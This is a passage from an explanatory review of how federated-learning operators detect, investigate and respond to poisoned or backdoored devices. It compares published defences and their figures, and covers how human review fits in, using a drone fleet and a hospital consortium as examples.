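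The score is meant to correct for rounds in which random selection picks more attackers than honest devices, making the honest group the smaller one. Syros and colleagues estimate that if 40 of 100 devices are malicious and 20 take part in each round, attackers will be in the majority in about a third of rounds. The correct figure is about 10%, with a tie in another 12%. Even so, a server that judged each round separately would regularly exclude the wrong group, while a running score lets honest devices recover from such rounds.

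The paper gives two versions of this rule, and the operator's choice between them determines how far it spares a device that is flagged only occasionally. In the text, any score above zero bars a device, whereas in the algorithm the score must reach a set threshold. With a penalty of 3, a reward of 1 and a threshold of 6, the first version keeps an honest drone out for the round in which it is flagged and for two clean rounds after that. Under the second, the drone stays in unless it collects several flags close together.

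A score based on detections can't reflect poisoning that the detector misses. Syros and colleagues tested a light version of DROP with only the grouping and penalties. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of devices malicious, the backdoor worked 0.1% of the time when the poisoned images amounted to 2.5% of the clean ones. When the attackers halved that share, their updates resembled those from honest devices and the backdoor worked 91.3% of the time. Full DROP, which also retrains a clean copy of the model, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.3%. But accuracy fell from about 87% to 76%, and with uneven data the backdoor still worked at least 80% of the time.

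### Penalising everyone in a bad round

Scores of this kind require the server to have access to individual updates. When secure aggregation hides them, as in the FPP method of Assumpcao and Villas, the server can only detect that a round made the model worse and identify which devices took part. It therefore multiplies every participant's reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one, with reputations capped at 1. The server is less likely to select devices with low reputations.

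In the tests with one attacker among 12 devices, the attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, which takes about 18 bad rounds. Honest devices stayed at 0.85 or above, because one good round makes up for one bad one.

This result depends on there being few attackers. Below the maximum, a device's reputation falls in the long run only if more than about 53% of its rounds are bad. Suppose the server picks six of the 12 devices at random and every round that includes an attacker is bad. With one attacker, about 45% of an honest device's rounds are bad at first, so its reputation holds up. With two attackers, about 73% are, and honest devices lose reputation too. The attackers lose it faster, so the server gradually selects them less and the honest devices can recover. In a consortium of hospitals, though, an honest member's score would meanwhile fall because of what others did, and it would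 have no individual update to defend itself with.

### Suspension and the way back

A suspension needs a rule for ending it, and the simplest is a fixed term. *FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for connected vehicles that looks for rounds in which the shared model's accuracy or loss becomes much worse. It suspends the devices common to those rounds for a set number of rounds.

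A suspension ends automatically, so a falsely suspected device cannot stay excluded forever just because nobody reviewed its case. But a poisoned device returns on the same terms. If two bad rounds lead to a suspension of 18 rounds, a device that poisons at every opportunity still takes part in a tenth of all rounds. Longer suspensions for repeat cases would reduce that share, but would also keep repeatedly suspected honest devices out for longer.

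The evidence for this method is thin. Islam and colleagues checked that their system found and suspended the devices that crossed the threshold, but they did not measure how many of those devices were malicious, which they say needs further research. They also accept that suspensions make participation less equal, which conflicts with the system's main aim.

Another part of the same system limits harm without anyone having to suspect a device. It caps how often each device may take part during training and requires a gap before the server can select that device again, so the limits also apply to an undetected attacker. The drone company could do this with little loss, since it has many drones with similar pictures, but a consortium of ten hospitals needs nearly every member in every round.

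*CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) makes a banned device's return depend on evidence instead of time. The server counts a device's penalties and bans it when the count passes a limit. If the server later judges the device to be honest, it lowers the count, and the device can rejoin once the count is below the limit. The server can judge this only if the banned device keeps training and sending updates, which the server leaves out of the model. This uses a drone's battery power with no immediate benefit to the model, but it gives the company fresh evidence, which a fixed-term suspension does not.

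In CoSIFL, each device also tests the server's new shared model on a few private examples and raises an alarm if that model does clearly worse than the device's own previous model. The server then compares the devices that raised an alarm with those that didn't and decides which group to rely on. If the alarm seems justified, the server can go back to the previous shared model. Accurate alarms increase a device's share of the payments for taking part, and frequent false alarms can lead to temporary exclusion.

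This could work badly for devices with rare data. A coastal drone's own model may recognise salt damage better than the shared model, even when nobody has poisoned anything. The drone would then raise an alarm when most others did not, and the server might penalise it for reporting a real weakness. An operator can avoid this by sending such alarms to a reviewer and penalising a device only if its alarm turns out to be dishonest.

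### Asking a device for more evidence

The responses so far rely on evidence that the server already has or can collect by waiting. In a challenge, the server requests new evidence from the device. Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, applies challenges to equipment that owners add to a vehicle after purchase, such as diagnostic plugs and trackers. "Zero trust" means that the system checks a device at every request instead of trusting it permanently once it has joined.

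The server gives each contribution to the shared model a score between 0 and 1 from four kinds of evidence:

- the size and direction of the update compared with others in the round
- its effect on the model's performance on separate validation data
- the condition of the device, including the age of its last attestation (a signed report of the software it is running)
- how the update compares with earlier ones that the server accepted from the same device

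The server accepts a contribution if its score is above 0.62 and the device passes all mandatory security checks. It rejects a contribution that scores below 0.45. If the score falls between these thresholds, the server gives the contribution less weight, and if the device is also requesting a software update, it issues a challenge. The challenge can be a fresh attestation, a request for more validation data or a review by a person. A device that fails the checks on its contributions may keep using the model for its own work until someone resolves the problem.

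In simulated rounds without attackers, the server accepted 91.4% of contributions, reduced the weight of 6.1% and rejected 2.5%. At these rates, the drone company would reduce the weight of 61 honest drones per round and reject 25. A system that rejected both groups would shut out 86, so the middle band replaces about 70% of those rejections with a reduced weight. When 20% of the participants were malicious, the server still accepted 18.7% of the poisoned contributions and 88.9% of the honest ones.

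When a device requests a software update, a separate part of the system allows the request, issues a challenge or quarantines the device. This decision took 44 milliseconds on average. The system wrongly quarantined devices in 2.6% of normal requests. Puppala had chosen the thresholds to keep this rate below 3%, so the result mainly shows that the tuning carried over to new data from the same simulation. A wrongful quarantine can delay a repair or a security patch, which might leave the device more vulnerable than before.

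All of these figures come from synthetic data. Puppala generated 144,000 five-minute records for 240 imaginary devices from 12 vendors, choosing the ranges of the readings and the share of attacks. In the training itself the participants were the 12 vendors, about eight of them per round, so a 20% share of attackers means one or two vendors. The results also contain a contradiction. They give the share of intrusions that each method detected when 20% of participants were malicious:

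| Method | According to the results table | According to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 69.0% | 61.2% |
| FedProx, which keeps local training closer to the shared model | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Puppala's system | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The advantage over FedProx is therefore either 9 or 16 points. Puppala says the results are not a field validation. The study is more useful as a detailed design than as evidence of how well it performs.

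The company can learn much more from a challenge than from another flag if the challenge tests something the detector cannot measure. Suppose a hijacked drone fails a fresh attestation 90% of the time and an honest drone fails 2% of the time. After one flag, the probability that a drone is poisoned is about 9%. If the drone then fails the attestation, the probability rises to about 81%, and if it passes, the probability falls to about 1%. The company could get the result within minutes, without waiting for another round.

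An attestation can only reveal changed software, though. A drone whose pictures someone has manipulated still passes because it runs the approved program. If half of the poisoned drones have manipulated pictures, passing the attestation lowers the probability only to about 5%. To check for a dirty lens or a coastal route, the operator needs a different challenge, such as having the drone photograph a test target or send a few pictures for inspection if the privacy rules allow it. The operator should choose the challenge according to the explanation it wants to rule out.

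### Containing a suspicious round

Sometimes the server has good reason to distrust a round but cannot tell which devices are responsible. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, present a defence called FedMAST that responds to the round as well as to individual devices. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The server measures 22 features of each update, such as its size, its direction and how its changes are spread over the layers of the network.
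2. It calculates three scores. They show how unusual the update is within the round, whether certain pairs of features fit together, and how far the update departs from a record of accepted updates.
3. It rejects a device if at least two of the three scores are too high. A separate score for slow drift can lead to rejection on its own once the device has taken part five times.
4. If fewer than five devices remain, the server readmits the least suspicious ones until it has five, but never those with extreme scores or a drift flag.
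5. If it has to readmit devices, if any device has a drift flag, or if the accepted group looks less normal than the rejected one, the server treats the whole round as suspicious.

When a round looked suspicious in the experiments, the server replaced the average of each parameter with the median, which limits the influence of extreme values. If fewer than three acceptable devices remain, it keeps the old model. It also stops adding to its record of trusted behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues call this pause "quarantine", although it applies to the record and not to any device. Without the pause, poisoned updates could enter the record and make later poisoning look normal. A rejected device can take part again the next time the server selects it.

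The experiments used 100 devices, ten per round, over 200 rounds on CIFAR-10. Against six attacks, FedMAST accepted at most 7.7% of poisoned updates and kept the backdoor's average success rate below 3% in the second half of training. The main tests used a fixed record from 50 rounds without attacks, so they are weak evidence for how well the quarantine protects a record that grows during an attack. In a test with no earlier record, the server accepted the poisoned updates of the first two rounds, and the backdoor worked about 20% of the time. The server rejected all 98 poisoned updates that followed.

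Requiring agreement between scores did not prevent false rejections. FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but five devices that sent only 6.5% of the honest updates accounted for 33.2% of the false rejections. The server rejected 69.2% of the honest updates from these five. In one experiment with very uneven data, the devices with the most false rejections had a fairly ordinary mix of image classes, so an operator could not have identified them by counting classes. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it would not have shown the loss of a rare class.

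The minimum of five devices keeps training from running out of participants, but it can force the server to accept suspicious updates. The median reduces this danger as long as most of the accepted devices are honest. When half of the ten devices in each round were malicious, the backdoor's success rate rose to an average of 8.2% and was 14.3% in the final round.

FedMAST filters every round, even when there is no attack. Han, Wu and colleagues argue in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that this wastes honest contributions, because attacks are rare in practice. Their system, CustodianFL, first compares each device's model with the last shared model and with the device's own previous one. If all are similar enough, the server uses every contribution. If any model is not, a second stage removes the models that are unusually far from a reference model.

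Han and colleagues name the second stage after the "3σ rule", which treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers, but their default cutoff is much stricter, at only half a standard deviation above the mean. They assume that the distances follow a normal distribution, in which case about 31% of honest devices in an attack-free round lie beyond that cutoff. Honest devices therefore depend almost entirely on the first stage for protection. If the first stage starts the second in 7% of attack-free rounds, honest devices lose about 2% of their contributions on average.

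A large fleet would trigger the second stage far more often, because a single unusual device is enough. If each honest drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of falling below the limit, a fleet of 1,000 will trigger it in about 63% of rounds. Most of the experiments used ten devices, and the largest used 100. The approach therefore suits a small consortium better than the drone company, unless the company starts filtering only when several drones look unusual.

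CustodianFL also lets participants check that the server followed its own rule. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Producing a proof took 33 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, and checking it took 3 milliseconds. An excluded hospital could use such a proof to rule out favouritism by the operator, but the proof would not show that the rule itself was fair to a hospital with unusual patients.

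### Attackers who adapt to the response

All of these responses follow rules that an attacker can learn or guess. A patient attacker can build up trust before doing any harm, or cause so little at a time that its score never falls far. Another attacker may try to get honest devices blamed so that the operator removes them. This risk is greater where the server penalises a whole group or acts on reports from other devices. Scores also lose their value if an excluded attacker can return under a new identity. FLARE assumes this is impossible, and Subramanian and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The drone company can largely prevent it by registering its aircraft, but an open network with anonymous members cannot.

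Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against a simulated attack designed with knowledge of its method but not of its current thresholds or records. FedMAST accepted none of the poisoned updates, while FLAME accepted 41% of them and the backdoor worked 26% of the time. This supports keeping the thresholds and records private, although an attacker who takes part for long enough may be able to infer some of them.

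One safeguard is a score that falls quickly and has a ceiling. With a ceiling, a year of good behaviour counts no more than a few weeks. FLARE's ceiling of 1 is still high. With the threshold at 0.5, a new device is excluded after two suspicious rounds, but a device with a perfect score is excluded only after six and keeps its full weight for the first three. An operator can shorten this delay by lowering the ceiling or by letting strong evidence override the score, as FedMAST does when it refuses to readmit devices with extreme scores. Puppala's mandatory checks have the same effect.

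Requiring several signals to agree makes evasion harder and false blame less likely, provided the signals fail for different reasons. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of honest devices and their errors were independent, at least two would agree on only 2.8% of them. FedMAST's false rejection rate was several times higher. Its three main scores all use features of the same update, so an honest device with unusual data can fail more than one at once. An attestation, a check of the camera and an analysis of the update are less likely to fail together. Puppala warns, however, that a stronger attacker could compromise the attestation as well.

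The operator can also cap how many devices the system may isolate without a person's approval. Suppose the drone company allows 20 automatic exclusions at a time, and no more than a quarter of the drones in any one region. If the detector flags 18 of the 20 coastal drones, at most five are excluded from training and the other 13 go to review. The company can still train on most of its pictures of salt damage, and an attacker who tries to frame honest drones can get only a few removed.

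A cap is dangerous if many devices really are poisoned. If a break-in affects 200 drones with identical software, the cap leaves at least 180 of them in training. The detector would flag about 270 drones instead of the usual 100 or slightly more, so the company would notice the change. It should then stop updating the shared model, as FedMAST does when too few acceptable devices remain. The drones can keep flying with the last version the company trusts, and their new pictures can be used for training later. Because an attacker could provoke such pauses to stall training, the company should limit how long a pause can last before a person has to decide what to do next.

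## What can a performance analysis establish?

A flag shows that a device's update or behaviour is unusual. A performance analysis is a search for the reason, which in the drone company's case may be sabotage, hijacked software, a fault or unusual pictures. An engineer or a program can carry it out in five steps. The second and third steps use held-out data, which are labelled examples that no device has trained on.

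| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for faults and background load | Whether the machine computes correctly | Whether its data are sound | Minutes to a few hours |
| Test the update on held-out data | Whether it performs badly on those data | Backdoors, and cases missing from the data | Under a minute per device |
| Compare the model with and without the device | Whether this device caused a drop | Small effects, and attackers who work together | One more test per device |
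| Examine the device's history | When the change began | Why it began | Short, if the server kept records |
| Send a controlled query | Whether the device responds as honest training would | Whether its data are sound | At least one round |

### Faults and background load

Faults and background load can look like poisoning. The simplest check for them is to repeat a calculation with a known answer. The company can stop all other programs on the flagged drone, give it a fixed starting model and set of clean pictures, and compare its update with the update from a healthy drone of the same type. If both drones use the same random settings, the updates should nearly match. Operators of training clusters run similar checks on suspect machines, and Amazon's check takes one to two hours.

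If the updates differ, the drone has a fault or altered software and needs attention either way. If they match, the drone can train correctly, and its data becomes the more likely problem. Hijacked software might train correctly only during the test, so the test should look like an ordinary round.

The same trial helps explain a flag from a runtime monitor. If the readings return to normal once the other programs stop, background load was the likely cause. If they are abnormal only when the drone trains on its own pictures, the pictures are the more likely cause, though they may be unusual rather than poisoned.

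### Testing the update on held-out data

Average accuracy deviation detection (AADD), an early method, tests each device's model separately. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022) had a server measure every model's accuracy on the same images and flag any whose accuracy fell too far below the average. A second version also compared accuracy class by class. They used ten devices, two of them poisoned, for 16 rounds on CIFAR-10, which gave 32 poisoned updates and 128 honest ones for each kind of poison.

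| Poison | Version | Poisoned updates caught (of 32) | Honest updates flagged (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | Overall accuracy | 16 | 3 |
| One class relabelled as another | Overall accuracy | 14 | 1 |
| One class given random labels | Overall accuracy | 6 | 3 |
| One class given random labels | Class by class | 22 | 3 |
| Device returns the model untrained | Class by class | 6 | 3 |

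The method missed many updates partly because the poison was weak. Valadi and colleagues aimed for attacks that lowered the shared model's accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 points. The test can still add a lot to an existing suspicion. After one flag from the original detector, a drone has about a 9% chance of being poisoned. Suppose this test fails half of poisoned drones and 2.3% of honest ones, as it did with random labels. Failing it then raises that chance to about 67%, and passing it lowers the chance to about 5%, assuming the test and the original detector make independent errors.

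Testing ten models on 10,000 images took three to four minutes, or about 20 seconds per model. At that speed, the company would need five to seven hours to test all 1,000 drones but only about 40 minutes to test the 109 or so that its detector flags in a round. Valadi and colleagues suggest combining the updates first and running the analysis while the devices train the next round. This doesn't delay training, and the server can discard a poisoned device's next update on arrival, but the device's first bad update will already be in the model.

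Every device in this experiment had the same mix of images. When the mix differs between devices, the test can penalise an honest device for specialising. The drone on the salty coast may produce a model that is good at recognising salt damage and slightly worse at everything else, and that model will fail if the test pictures come from inland. The class-by-class version doesn't solve this, because it leaves out any class that some devices lack. An attacker could poison the salt-damage class and the test would not detect it.

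A better test measures accuracy separately for each region and type of damage. If the coastal drone's update improves accuracy on coastal pictures, its data are probably useful even if the update's overall score is low. The company would need an inspector to supply labelled coastal pictures for this test.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

If a backdoor's trigger appears in 5 of 10,000 test pictures, even a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The clean training runs by Valadi and colleagues varied by about 0.2 points, so the operator couldn't distinguish a 0.05-point drop from normal variation. The operator can't add pictures with the trigger to the test set, because only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

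A backdoor may have side effects, however. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, look for them by having other devices check each new version of the shared model on their own data. Each of these validators works as follows:

1. For each class, it measures how often the model misses that class and how often the model wrongly chooses it.
2. It calculates how much these error rates changed from the previous version.
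3. It compares the change with those between earlier accepted versions.
4. It votes to reject the new version if the change is unusually large.

The server rejects the new model if enough validators object. The required number has to allow for dishonest validators and for honest ones whose data are too limited for them to judge the model. If two of ten validators are malicious and a quarter of the honest ones can't judge, Andreina and colleagues' formula requires six objections, or 75% of the eight honest validators.

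In the main tests on CIFAR-10, a single attacker made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. No validator had such pictures. With a history of 20 model changes and five votes required, the validators caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected about 2% to 3% of clean ones. A server using the same check on its own data also caught every poisoned model but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean ones. Each setting involved at most 15 poisoned updates, so the true miss rate could still be nearly a fifth.

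On a set of handwritten characters, the method missed every attack when it compared each change with only ten earlier ones, but caught every attack when it used 20. A validator that has not kept earlier versions must download 21 of them, which is a burden for a drone with a slow connection.

This check shows that something went wrong in a round but doesn't identify the device responsible. It is also designed to catch sudden changes, so an attacker might evade it by building up a backdoor over many rounds and keeping each change within the normal range.

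### A judge model chosen by the devices

More recent work tests how an update behaves during training instead of how accurate it is. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that the devices maintain together. Each device uses a public data set to train a "judge" to recognise what gradients, which indicate how to change a model, look like in clean training. The judge summarises the gradients in 45 numbers and flags unusual combinations. The devices vote on which judge to use, test every update with it and accept an update only if more than half of them approve.

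With 25% of devices relabelling dogs as cats in 35% of their data, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of poisoned updates in most of the test, and its F1 score was usually 70% to 75%. These figures imply that only 54% to 62% of its flags were correct and that it flagged roughly 20% to 28% of honest devices. At these rates, if only 1% of devices were poisoned, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

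The vote is also weak because the devices test each candidate judge only on clean data and pass it if it raises no alarm. An attacker could therefore submit a judge that never flags anything, and it would get a perfect score. Adding some deliberately poisoned examples to the test would prevent this. Carney and colleagues tested only wrong labels, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors or manipulated updates.

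### Comparing the model with and without the device

To establish that a particular device caused a drop in performance, the server can rebuild the shared model without that device's update. DTrust, part of a system for detecting malicious web traffic, does this when a participant complains. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, describe the process:

1. Each organisation keeps a small set of verified examples and tests every new shared model on it.
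2. If the loss is well above the lowest loss so far, the organisation sends its examples to the server and names the best earlier version.
3. The server verifies the examples and confirms that the earlier version did better on them.
4. It rebuilds the latest model without one organisation's update and measures the loss again.
5. If the loss falls by more than a set proportion, the server removes that organisation and its update, and asks it to investigate.

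In the experiments, five of 30 participants taught the model to ignore one kind of attack and scaled up their updates. Another five had correctly labelled examples of that attack. The table shows detection performance after one day of training, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Attack that the poisoners hid | Clean training | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, with DTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
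| Attack on home routers | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Exploit of a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

DTrust detected the poisoning within two hours, in fewer than four 30-minute rounds. It could do so because some participants held examples of the hidden attack. If nobody had any, no participant would have seen its loss rise.

This comparison works best in small groups. When one of 1,000 drones sends an update of normal size, removing it changes the average by about a thousandth, and the effect on accuracy is usually too small to measure. The company can instead apply the drone's update to the model at full strength, as AADD in effect does, or remove the drone's updates from many rounds at once.

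Attackers who work together can also hide each other's influence. If five devices push the model the same way, removing one leaves the other four, so the loss may hardly fall. Testing every group of five among 30 devices would require 142,506 comparisons, so the server needs other evidence to decide which devices to remove together.

### Examining the device's history

Saved models and updates can show when a problem began. Ongun and colleagues suggest extending DTrust to measure the combined effect of a device's last several updates, which would help against an attacker who does a little harm in each round. This measurement is only approximate, as is subtracting a barred car's past updates.

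The company can compare the date a drone's updates changed with its maintenance and flight records. If the updates changed on the day the drone moved to the coast, the new route is the likely explanation. If they changed after an unexplained remote login, hijacking is more likely. If the updates from 50 drones changed on the day of a software update, the software update is the most likely cause, and isolating the drones one by one would not address it. A drone's history isn't conclusive on its own, since an attacker may start on the day of a route change or may have poisoned the drone before the records begin.

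### Sending a controlled query

The server can also alter what it sends to the device and observe how the device's update changes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues use this in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* to distinguish an attacker from an honest device with unusual data. An honest device keeps moving the model towards its own data, so a small change in what it receives should not greatly change the direction of its update. In the attacks they consider, the attacker calculates each update to do the most damage, and these updates change more erratically.

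To create the query, the server scales the device's last update to length 1 and slightly alters its direction. It sends the result to the device as if it were the group's combined update. The device trains and returns a new update *g*. The server calculates an abnormality score of −*S* / ‖*g*‖, where *S* is the cosine similarity between the query and *g*. A positive score means that *g* points against the query, and it lowers the device's trust score. Each device starts with a trust score of 1 and loses a tenth of the abnormality score per query, so a device that scores 0.5 every time reaches zero after 20 queries and is excluded.

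Yan and colleagues intend the formula to treat larger updates as more suspicious, but it does so only when the answer agrees with the query. When the answer points the other way, a larger update lowers the score. An attacker could therefore reduce the penalty by scaling up a hostile update, unless the server also limits the size of updates.

The method still did well in the paper's experiments. When 20% of devices were malicious, the handwritten characters were unevenly distributed across devices and the attacker knew the honest updates, accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 81.5% under five attacks, compared with 82.4% without any attack or defence. Two leading alternatives, FLTrust and DnC, fell to 71.5% and 6.9% respectively under the attack that hurt each most.

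An attacker who tries to recognise the queries and behave well during them is harder to stop. Accuracy under one such attack was 34.6% at the lowest query rate and 80.1% at a rate 20 times higher. But frequent queries slow training, because the server doesn't update the shared model in rounds it uses for testing.

A query shows whether a device's answers are consistent with ordinary training, but not whether its data are sound. If a drone trains normally on mislabelled pictures, its model also moves consistently towards its own data, so the drone may well pass the query, just as it would pass an attestation. Yan and colleagues designed the method for attacks on overall performance and say that backdoors need additional measures.

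### Justifying removal with feature attributions

A company that removes a device may have to explain why, and a distance between two vectors with millions of coordinates is hard to explain. Feature attributions show which parts of an input influenced a model's answer. A common method, SHAP, scores each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added, across all possible orders of adding the features.

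Suppose a model estimates the probability that an insulator is damaged. It gives 10% with no features, 30% with rust alone, 50% with a crack alone and 90% with both. Adding the crack raises the estimate by 40 points if it is added first and by 60 if it is added after the rust, so its attribution is the average, 50 points. By the same calculation, the rust gets 30. The two attributions add up to the full rise from 10% to 90%.

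In *SHERPA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues calculate attributions for each device's model on a few reference inputs and group similar attributions. In one test, three of ten devices had swapped the labels of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. When their models predicted "1", the attributions resembled those for "7" in the other devices' models. A reviewer can see from such a result which classes are affected.

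The main detection tests used 20 devices, half of them with random labels.

| Data | Poisoned devices detected | Honest devices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 0% |
| Clothing | 92% | 6% |
| Network attacks (NSL-KDD) | 98% | 24.4% |
| Network attacks (5G-NIDD) | 86% | 16.4% |

More reference inputs make the method more reliable but slower. In a separate test on handwritten digits, using ten reference images instead of one reduced the false positive rate from 15.4% to 0.4% but increased the computing time from 0.5 to 5.1 seconds.

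An attribution can show that two models use different evidence for the same answer, but not which of them is right. For example, when a group contains conflicting labels, the published algorithm raises the suspicion score of every device in it, including the honest ones. In the example with swapped digits, all ten devices' scores would rise by the same amount, which would not separate the three culprits from the rest. The server would need clean labelled data or a trusted majority to decide which devices were wrong.

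An attribution doesn't prove intent either. A careless technician and a saboteur who swap the same labels produce the same pattern. An honest coastal drone may rely on rust where inland drones rely on cracks, and so look suspicious. A backdoor may not show up in the attributions if the reference inputs don't contain its trigger. Sandeepa and colleagues tested only poisoned labels. Attributions are therefore most useful for helping a reviewer decide what to examine next, such as the labels of two particular classes.

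### When the server sees only groups

Most of these tests require the server to see each device's update. Secure aggregation prevents that by revealing only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of devices agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Under secure aggregation, DTrust could only revert to an earlier model, as Ongun and colleagues acknowledge. BaFFLe still works because it checks only the combined model.

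Group testing can recover some of the lost information. It tests several overlapping groups and infers from the results which members are responsible. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to federated learning and gives an example with five devices, here called A to E. The first group contains A, B and D, and the second contains B, C and E. The server sees one sum per group and tests each for poisoning. If the tests are always right, the results mean the following.

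| First group (A, B, D) | Second group (B, C, E) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | All five are honest |
| Poisoned | Clean | A, D or both are poisoned |
| Clean | Poisoned | C, E or both are poisoned |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | B may be poisoned, or at least one device in each group, so nobody is cleared |

In the last case, the method flags all five devices. If one device is poisoned, this happens only when that device is B, which has a 20% chance. If two are poisoned, it happens for eight of the ten possible pairs. Group testing therefore works well only when poisoned devices are rare.

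Testing more groups gives a clearer answer. Suppose nine hospitals are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server tests each row and each column, making six tests in total. If one hospital is poisoned, exactly one row and one column test positive, and the poisoned hospital is where they cross. If two hospitals in different rows and columns are poisoned, two rows and two columns test positive. These cross at four hospitals, so the server suspects all four, although two are honest.

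The groups also determine how much privacy remains. If the server knew the sum for A, B and C and the sum for A and B, it could subtract the second from the first to get C's update. In the five-device example and in the grid, no combination of sums involves fewer than three devices, so each device has the same protection as in secure aggregation among three. Hospitals would have to decide whether that is enough.

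Xhemrishi and colleagues tested their method with wrong labels on three image collections. They report that, with 15 devices and CIFAR-10, it found and removed malicious devices with few errors, and that attacks succeeded much less often than under a rival defence based on a geometric median, which limits the pull of extreme updates. They designed the method for up to about 50 organisations. The group tests also make mistakes, because combining updates dilutes the poison, and they share all the weaknesses of accuracy tests.

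### Analysis after a crash

Sometimes the analysis begins only after the device has failed. A crashed drone may be destroyed or out of reach, along with the model it was using. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues (2026), in *FIRA*, address drones that keep training their own models in flight, where an attacker can poison the training by placing misleading objects in front of the camera. Their system works in four stages:

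1. Before the flight, it maps how information passes from the sensors through the model to the motors.
2. During the flight, it sends selected readings to the ground, together with changes in the parts of the model that most influence its answers.
3. After a crash, it finds the first abnormal motor behaviour and traces the chain of commands backwards.
4. It applies the recorded changes to a copy of the model on the ground and searches that copy for a backdoor.

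Drone connections, typically 0.25 to 5 megabits per second, are too slow to send the whole model repeatedly. Huang and colleagues found that they could detect the poisoning from just 5% of the neuron groups (sets of neurons that detect related features).

To attribute a crash to a poisoned model, an investigator needs evidence that the model was poisoned and that its command led to the crash. A drone with a poisoned model may crash because its battery is flat, and a drone with a sound model may crash because the wind is too strong for it to carry out a correct command. FIRA is one of the few methods here that help to distinguish poisoning from faults and weather.

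The system correctly identified the cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%) caused by backdoored models. The crashes covered four kinds of mission and two common flight-control programs. This detection rate doesn't show how often the system would wrongly attribute a crash to a sound model. According to Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, the system also distinguished attacks from mechanical and environmental causes, and it doesn't need the drone's source code.

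The company would have to install the system before the flight, because it can't recover data the drone didn't transmit. Huang and colleagues also assume that no malicious code runs on the drone, so the results don't cover a drone with hijacked software. In a fleet that shares one model, finding a backdoor in the wreck would not show that the crashed drone had planted it. The company would have to stop using that version of the model on every drone and search the server's records for the source.

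## How much does human review add?

A human reviewer can use information the detector lacks, such as a drone's flight plan, and can weigh harms to different people against each other. How much review improves the outcome depends on when the reviewer steps in, how many cases are waiting, and how readily the reviewer accepts the software's suggestions.

### Approval, supervision or audit

| Arrangement | What the person does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
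|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agrees to each isolation before it happens | Costly halts, and exclusion from a small group | A poisoned device does harm while the case waits |
| Supervision | Reviews automatic isolations and can reverse them | Fast harm, if isolation is easy to reverse | An honest device stays out until somebody looks |
| Policy and audit | Sets thresholds and caps, then checks a sample of results | Large fleets and minor measures | Mistakes about single devices come to light late |

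One operator can use all of these. The drone company could leave one-round exclusions to a policy, supervise suspensions, and require approval before grounding a drone. A hijacked drone in flight is the hard case, because it can do harm quickly and halting it is disruptive. The software could order it to land at a safe site and give a person one minute to cancel the order.

Requiring a reviewer to approve each exclusion causes no harmful delay if the reviewer answers before the server next combines the updates. If the drones train once a day, a reviewer who answers within a few hours keeps a bad update out of the model just as an automatic rule would. If a round takes ten minutes, the server has to exclude the device first and have the reviewer check the decision afterwards.

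*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that oversight from a distance scales well but detects harm to individuals late. A fraud-control scheme in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) limits this risk by letting software decide only the kinds of case for which recent random audits support it, and leaving the rest to analysts.

Audits reveal wrongful exclusions much more easily than missed attackers. At the rates assumed earlier for the drone fleet, only about one unflagged drone in 1,800 is poisoned. Two reviewers who spent nearly all their time checking 45 unflagged drones a day would find a poisoned one about every 40 days. The company still needs the separate test with drones it has poisoned itself to measure what the detector misses.

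### Do people judge suspected devices well?

No published experiment appears to have measured how accurately people judge suspected devices in distributed learning. The closest work is on visual tools for engineers. *VADAF* (Meng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a display that shows each device's accuracy and loss over time, its distance from the shared model, and the classes it confuses. In one example, a user picked out a device whose model barely improved despite many rounds of training. The cause was handwritten digits that were skewed or partly missing, not an attack.

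The user could establish this only by opening the device's training images, which a federated operator normally cannot do. A professor and two doctoral students praised the tool in interviews, but the evaluation did not measure how often they reached the right conclusion. The evaluation of *HetVis* (2022), a tool for exploring uneven data, also relied on the opinions of three researchers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *FedCare*, went further with a tool that assesses whether a failure is malicious, estimates its effect and recommends a defence to the analyst. A press release from Frontiers Journals (2026), *FedCare*, calls this kind of supervision more reliable than fully automatic methods. The two case studies it describes compare training with and without the tool's diagnosis, so they do not separate the analyst's contribution from the software's. (The "reviewers" in *FedReview*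 (2024) are other devices that rank updates, not people.)

Any estimate of what human review adds therefore has to come from similar work, mostly in security operations centres, where analysts sort alerts about possible attacks on computer networks.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

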